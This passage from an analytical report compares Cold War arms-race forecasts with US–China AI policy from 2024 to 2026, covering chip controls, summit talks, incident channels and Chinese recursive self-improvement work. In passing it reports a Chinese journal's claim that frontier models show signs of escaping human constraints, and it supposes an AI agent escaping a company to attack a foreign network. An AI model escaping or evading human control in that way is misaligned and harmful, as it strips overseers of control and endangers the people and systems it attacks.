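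Truman approved the hydrogen bomb project at a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When his advisers nodded, he said that the United States had no choice. He apparently did not ask how the Soviets would respond if offered a deal. He publicly promised to continue the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

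The essay argues that Truman could instead have sought an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs, since neither country could be sure of having a working weapon without a test that the other would notice. Nobody developed Fermi and Rabi's idea into such a proposal or presented it to Truman, and neither government asked the other about alternatives. The essay also cites the physicist Herbert York, who later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test, it would have had time to catch up, protected by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. If he was right, a short lead mattered much less than the Joint Chiefs feared.

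It is much less clear that the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban. The Soviets had probably begun their own project by then, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not see why they would follow an American example. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence against unilateral restraint, but weaker evidence against an agreement that each side could check for itself.

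Domestic politics could also explain Truman's decision. Edward Teller, other scientists and Senator Brien McMahon lobbied for the hydrogen bomb, while its opponents hardly campaigned. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman's complaint that the military was "blitzing" him into it, but adds that he seems to have had little real doubt. An Oxford University Press account of the meeting says he had made up his mind beforehand. Secrecy also narrowed the debate. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had.

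The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device less than a year later.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The next year American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within three or four years. The United States had none in service, and many people feared that a surprise attack could destroy its bombers on the ground.

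Senior Democrats and the Air Force believed in this "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 election campaign. President Eisenhower doubted it, partly because U-2 spy planes had found no large deployment, but he could not reveal the flights. Soviet leaders knew the forecast was false, but Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

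Eisenhower sped up several missile programmes after Sputnik, and Kennedy expanded them in 1961. That September, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States had planned its arsenal around the force the Soviet Union might acquire, and would have needed fewer weapons if it had had better information about Soviet plans. But Air Force pressure, campaign promises and the Berlin crisis of 1961 also help to explain why the expansion continued after the missile gap had disappeared.

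Correcting the forecast did not end the competition. Better information reassured Washington, but when the American government announced in October 1961 that it was well ahead, the announcement ended Khrushchev's bluff and made Moscow look weaker. Some historians think this exposure was one reason he sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, before the United States had built any of its bomb factories, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. If the reaction spread, it would kill everyone, whoever had built the bomb. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was almost certainly impossible because the burning gas would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it.

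The scientists believed the reassuring calculation and continued. Arthur Compton, who supervised part of the project, later said he would have stopped work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. He also wrote that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. If Compton's account is accurate, at least one senior official would have given up a potentially decisive weapon to avoid a very small shared risk. But he gave this account long after the war, and nobody had to make that choice. In 1946, Teller and two colleagues again concluded that the reaction would not spread, but they recommended further work because the theory lacked a good experimental basis.

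We can learn little from this case about how rivals respond to a danger they both believe in, because the Americans kept the calculation secret. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Heisenberg gave him no definite answer when he asked whether a chain reaction might spread out of control, and that the prospect did not please Hitler. This may have added to Germany's caution, but the evidence comes from a man defending his reputation.

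The hydrogen bomb is a better test of how officials respond when a shared danger is still uncertain. In November 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that it hoped to have a tentative answer on atmospheric contamination soon. He did not make his decision on the bomb depend on that answer. However, contamination severe enough to be a shared danger would have required several explosions, unlike igniting the atmosphere, and officials could still hope to build the weapon without using it.

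### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues forecast that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill much of the planet. They thought temperatures in the middle of continents could fall far below freezing for weeks, even in summer. The people of a country that launched a successful first strike might therefore starve even if no nuclear weapon exploded on its territory.

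Soviet scientists soon published similar findings, and researchers from both countries discussed them over a public satellite link. This is the closest historical example of rivals producing the same forecast of catastrophe. But the main Soviet simulation adapted an older American climate model and used similar assumptions about smoke, so it was not a fully independent check.

Leaders on both sides took nuclear winter seriously in public. In a 1985 interview, Ronald Reagan compared it to the year without a summer that followed a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption, and asked what a whole nuclear war would do if one volcano could do that. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. In 1987, the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and they later cut their long-range arsenals.

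This is weak evidence that the forecast caused the cuts. Reagan had hated the idea of nuclear war for years and had already announced his missile defence programme, while Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and had seen the effects of radiation after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Gorbachev made his comment more than a decade after the events, and it doesn't show how much the science influenced him compared with his other motives. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was possible but very uncertain, and that it strengthened the case for existing policy, including missile defence. Both countries kept modernising their forces.

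The science also became less alarming in 1986, when Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and found much milder cooling, which some called "nuclear autumn". Sagan had suggested that arsenals would be safe below a threshold of very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, but nobody knew where it was. In the threshold experiments described earlier, that sort of doubt was enough to destroy cooperation. The two superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, so either could make large cuts without approaching the threshold or losing its ability to retaliate.

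### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Nixon's advisers reviewed America's biological weapons and judged that they would add little to the power of a country that already had nuclear weapons. Germs act slowly, their spread depends on the weather, and an epidemic could reach the attacker's own population. But American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work over large areas, and they were cheap enough for much poorer countries to copy. The United States therefore had more to lose than to gain if other countries acquired them.

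Nixon believed this assessment. In November 1969 he renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons but has no inspection system.

Public anger may also have influenced Nixon. Thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near an Army site in Utah that tested nerve gas, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up germ weapons was a small concession because the military did not value them highly.

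Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded their own programme. From about 1973 they hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. Some former officials said they had never believed the Americans had ended their programme. The Soviet military also hoped that new genetic engineering techniques would produce better weapons, and it had little fear of discovery because there were no inspections.

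Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of cooperation against a shared danger, but that description fits the treaty better than the signatories' conduct. Restraint was worthwhile for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did, so it did not need to trust its rival. The Soviet Union apparently saw more to gain from the weapons, and it cheated even though it faced the same danger of uncontrolled epidemics.

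### What the cases cannot show

These cases are few, and several are connected. The British forecast helped produce the American bomb, which spurred the Soviet one, and the Soviet test led to the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Those cases look more like stages of a single race than separate tests of what forecasts do.

Hindsight also affects which forecasts people remember. In May 1941 the Academy's first review listed three military uses of fission, including the bomb and scattering radioactive material to kill people. The United States studied radiological weapons for years, but they never became the object of a great arms race, and histories of decisive weapons seldom mention them. A fair test would include all the forecasts that governments ignored and the promised weapons that disappointed them. It would also need better evidence from Moscow, because historians know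 far less about how leaders there weighed their choices.

Almost none of the cases involved a forecast that both rivals produced and trusted. Germany did not share the British forecast, and the Soviet Union knew the missile gap was false. By 1946 both sides understood what an atomic bomb could do, but they had learned it from a weapon that already existed. American and Soviet scientists published similar results on nuclear winter, but neither government committed itself to them.

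The catastrophes also differ from loss of control of AI. A state could own nuclear or biological weapons for decades without causing a nuclear winter or an epidemic, so a government could accept the forecast and keep building weapons as long as it expected never to use them. Igniting the atmosphere was the only feared disaster that a single test could have caused, and calculations largely removed that fear three years before the test.

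## What governments did as both forecasts gained credence, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing heard both forecasts about AI, often from the same people. The forecast of dominance influenced policy first.

### Dominance becomes American policy

The United States was trying to hold back Chinese AI before most of today's forecasts appeared. In October 2022 it banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* attributes the tightening to a belief that superintelligence was only a few years away. On that view, keeping the chips needed to build it out of China for those years would give the United States a permanent economic and military advantage. The same thinking led to the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which restricted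 chip exports to much of the world.

The best-known version of the forecast was *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that AI doing its own research could reach superintelligence soon afterwards. He expected the US government to eventually run the project, and he wanted companies to secure their research against Chinese spies immediately. He also took loss of control seriously, but he saw it as another reason to be well ahead, since a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety. But a real rival, unlike the teams in *Racing to the precipice*, can speed up in response and shrink the lead.

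Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a Manhattan Project-like programme to reach AGI first among its recommendations to Congress. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, a claim that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's later research did not support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the commission's proposal as one of a growing number of calls for government involvement. It describes superintelligence as a possible "unmatched strategic advantage" and says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, racing would extend the American lead less than its advocates hope, because China could steal much of the research.

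In his first week back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an order making it US policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". He also hosted the launch of Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes the fear behind this policy, which is that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI.

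The White House called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and compared the contest to the space race. The plan recommended lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls. It also called for more research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for testing of frontier models for national security risks. Officials treated the poor understanding of AI as a problem to solve during the race, not as a reason to slow down.

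Vice President JD Vance had explained the difficulty two months earlier in an interview with *The New York Times*. He said he had read the work of an author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race with China can end with AI exterminating humanity. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Trade interests sometimes outweighed the forecast of dominance. The Trump administration repealed the diffusion rule in May 2025. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell a powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Brookings argued that looser controls might be right because AI progress seemed to have stalled. Later progress has undermined that judgement, but the argument still shows how much the case for chip controls depends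 on when people expect superintelligence. A government that was sure a short lead would be decisive would have little reason to sell its rival chips that could help it catch up.

### Talks before the alarm

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks on AI risk, but announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments could easily accept this, since neither was proposing to hand those decisions to AI. They held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office.

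In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Neither the American nor the Chinese government adopted the proposal.

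In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to restart the AI talks.

### September 2026

That September, people working on AI gave much starker warnings. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned over what he considered reckless safety risks. Another, a senior safety researcher, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10 percent. The Chinese press covered the warnings within days, including a *Global Times* article, translated by Cowhig (2026), which reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

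Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then announced a precautionary slowdown. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also slow its development, and that competition did not justify recklessness. Both were voluntary decisions by companies in the leading country. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

Trump rejected the idea the next day, 13 September, while speaking in Ireland. He blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He said the United States was ahead and should stay there because "whoever wins with AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). This resembles what David Tan calls the saviour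 premium, in which a state treats its own victory as a safety measure.

Trump's officials were already discussing AI with China. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls, one of the main ways the United States was trying to stay ahead. Two days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage AI rather than rein it in, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*.

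Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September and said at the summit that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's new name for all AI, and said both leaders had adopted the term. But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the official Chinese report, called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

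Both governments announced that they would discuss AI's risks, so each knows that the other considers them worth discussing, and both know that this knowledge is shared. But they did not endorse a common forecast. Neither announcement gave a probability of losing control of AI, or even named it as a risk.

The incident channel was similarly vague. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. Still, if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese network, for example, a quick warning through the channel might stop China from mistaking the accident for sabotage and retaliating. The channel would not slow either country's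 programme, just as the 1963 hotline did not stop the superpowers from building more nuclear weapons.

On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming and accused people raising those fears of wanting to stop American progress. He also said he would rather not open American AI to China while the United States was "leading by a lot". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

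ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a voluntary safety agreement on 29 September between the White House and American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The agreement does not cover Chinese companies, and it restrains the American ones only as long as they choose to keep it.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American aims for the dialogue on 10 November, eight days before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. He expected them to keep competing for AI supremacy as they did so.

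Sharing testing methods could make each government less inclined to think that only its rival's AI is dangerous. But it does not let either government verify how fast the other is working, and a state could adopt all of its rival's tests and still race.

The two sides had met at least once by then. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that they held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade consultations in the United States. Their leaders formally established the dialogue later, at their summit. The next session had not yet taken place on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

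Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed "to do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). It is unclear what the guardrails would be, or whether officials held the separate session planned for November.

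The statement on military decisions could cover more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Trump's remark about guardrails was a clear change in tone from September, when he had dismissed the danger, but neither leader announced a binding limit.

### How China describes the danger

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually stark warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals humans had not expected and might even threaten human survival, and added that no country could manage such risks alone.

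Matt Sheehan, cited by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others read it as the journal's opinion, not a change in policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so some readers may not have taken it as a prediction of runaway self-improvement. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the wording is less likely to have been a slip.

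Qing Yuan recommends monitoring, early warnings, emergency responses and firm safety limits, but also wants room for industry to experiment and does not call for a slowdown. The article blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls that it says have damaged trust and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. Because the major powers are unlikely to agree on everything soon, it suggests that they start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on those might build trust, but it would not directly prevent loss of control.

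The warning also serves China's diplomatic interests, because a danger that no country can manage alone strengthens China's case against American export controls. The warning may still be sincere, since a government can believe in a danger and also use it to bargain.

Xi's own statements are milder. In a speech at a July 2026 conference in Shanghai, he described AI as a new engine of economic growth and said it must remain safe and controllable, according to Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). At the same conference, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help developing countries build and govern AI. Chen's *People's Daily* article *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (陈, 2026) combined calls for human control with a promise that China would speed up breakthroughs in AI theory, core technology and chips by 2030. American and Chinese officials thus both wanted faster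 progress and better safety, though Chinese officials talked less about beating a rival.

### What Chinese laboratories are building

Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, the process *Qiushi* warned about, in which AI helps to build better AI. In June, Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on it. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report setting out five stages by which AI could progress to improving itself without human intervention, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

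Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, raised 33.5 billion yuan in the same month that Amodei called for a slowdown, and earmarked 60 percent of it for recursive self-improvement. Ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reports that one of Zhipu's models spent two weeks improving the software that runs it and roughly tripled the amount of work the system could handle. Co-founder Tang Jie said that this was still far from full recursive self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop" already existed. Humans still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change.

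The system ran on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. If Chinese companies can do this kind of work without American chips, export controls will delay them less than the controls' supporters in Washington hoped.

Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Tang considers self-improvement a critical path to AGI but expects it to create new risks for human oversight. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence.

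ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* supports part of this impression. China's current Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, which makes it harder to argue that Beijing is interested only in ordinary applications. But Chinese scientists generally do not expect a rapid, software-driven intelligence explosion. If their government agrees, it could still want AGI, but it has less reason to fear that a short American lead would be decisive or that a self-improving system would suddenly escape control.

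Some Chinese commentators doubt that AI's economic benefits are so large. The scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that the productivity gains remain concentrated among software developers and data centre operators, with little benefit to other industries.

Chinese companies also publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. Zhou's September 2026 commentary, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as examples. A company that thought it was a few months from a decisive advantage would be unlikely to give its model to its rivals. But free models are a good way for a company that is behind to win users and undercut the leader's prices.

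Zhou also says the gap between the two countries is narrowing, citing a ranking that put Kimi K3 fourth out of 189 models. Trump says the American lead is large. If American officials came to share Zhou's view, they might compete harder. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, closely matched rivals do so when small leads matter.

### Why talk and racing grew together

Trump and Xi had agreed to restart AI talks four months before the September alarm, so the forecast of lost control did not start the 2026 talks by itself. The first session was part of a trade negotiation that also covered tariffs and new councils for trade and investment. A treasury secretary who wanted to steady the wider relationship could have promoted an AI dialogue even if he thought catastrophe was very unlikely.

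The alarm probably made AI more prominent in the talks. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit. In the week of the summit, OpenAI had called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about threats. The governments accepted a version of this modest idea but did not agree to the slowdown Amodei had called for.

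Domestic politics also influenced both governments. Trump presented restrictions on AI as an attack on American success, which made it politically harder for him to endorse them. Puel (2026) writes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that in China, racing for AI and preserving the Party's control are inseparable. Chinese leaders could therefore support strict control of AI to protect their own power, whether or not they fear that AI will escape human control.

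Commercial competition could explain much of the racing. Zhipu would have had reason to improve its models, and American companies to build data centres, even if no government had thought about decisive strategic advantage. Government policy, especially the American chip controls and the Action Plan, is better evidence of a belief that AI could bring dominance. But the controls began before the best-known forecasts, and the later H200 decision shows that the American government would relax them for other reasons.

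The record therefore gives moderate support to the claim that belief in dominance encourages racing. It is a much weaker test of whether a forecast of catastrophe that both governments trusted would lead to restraint, because they had no such forecast. In September Trump publicly compared fears of catastrophe to hoaxes. In November a Party journal took the danger seriously, but Xi had not used its language in his July speech or at the September summit, and Chinese companies kept working on self-improving AI. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.
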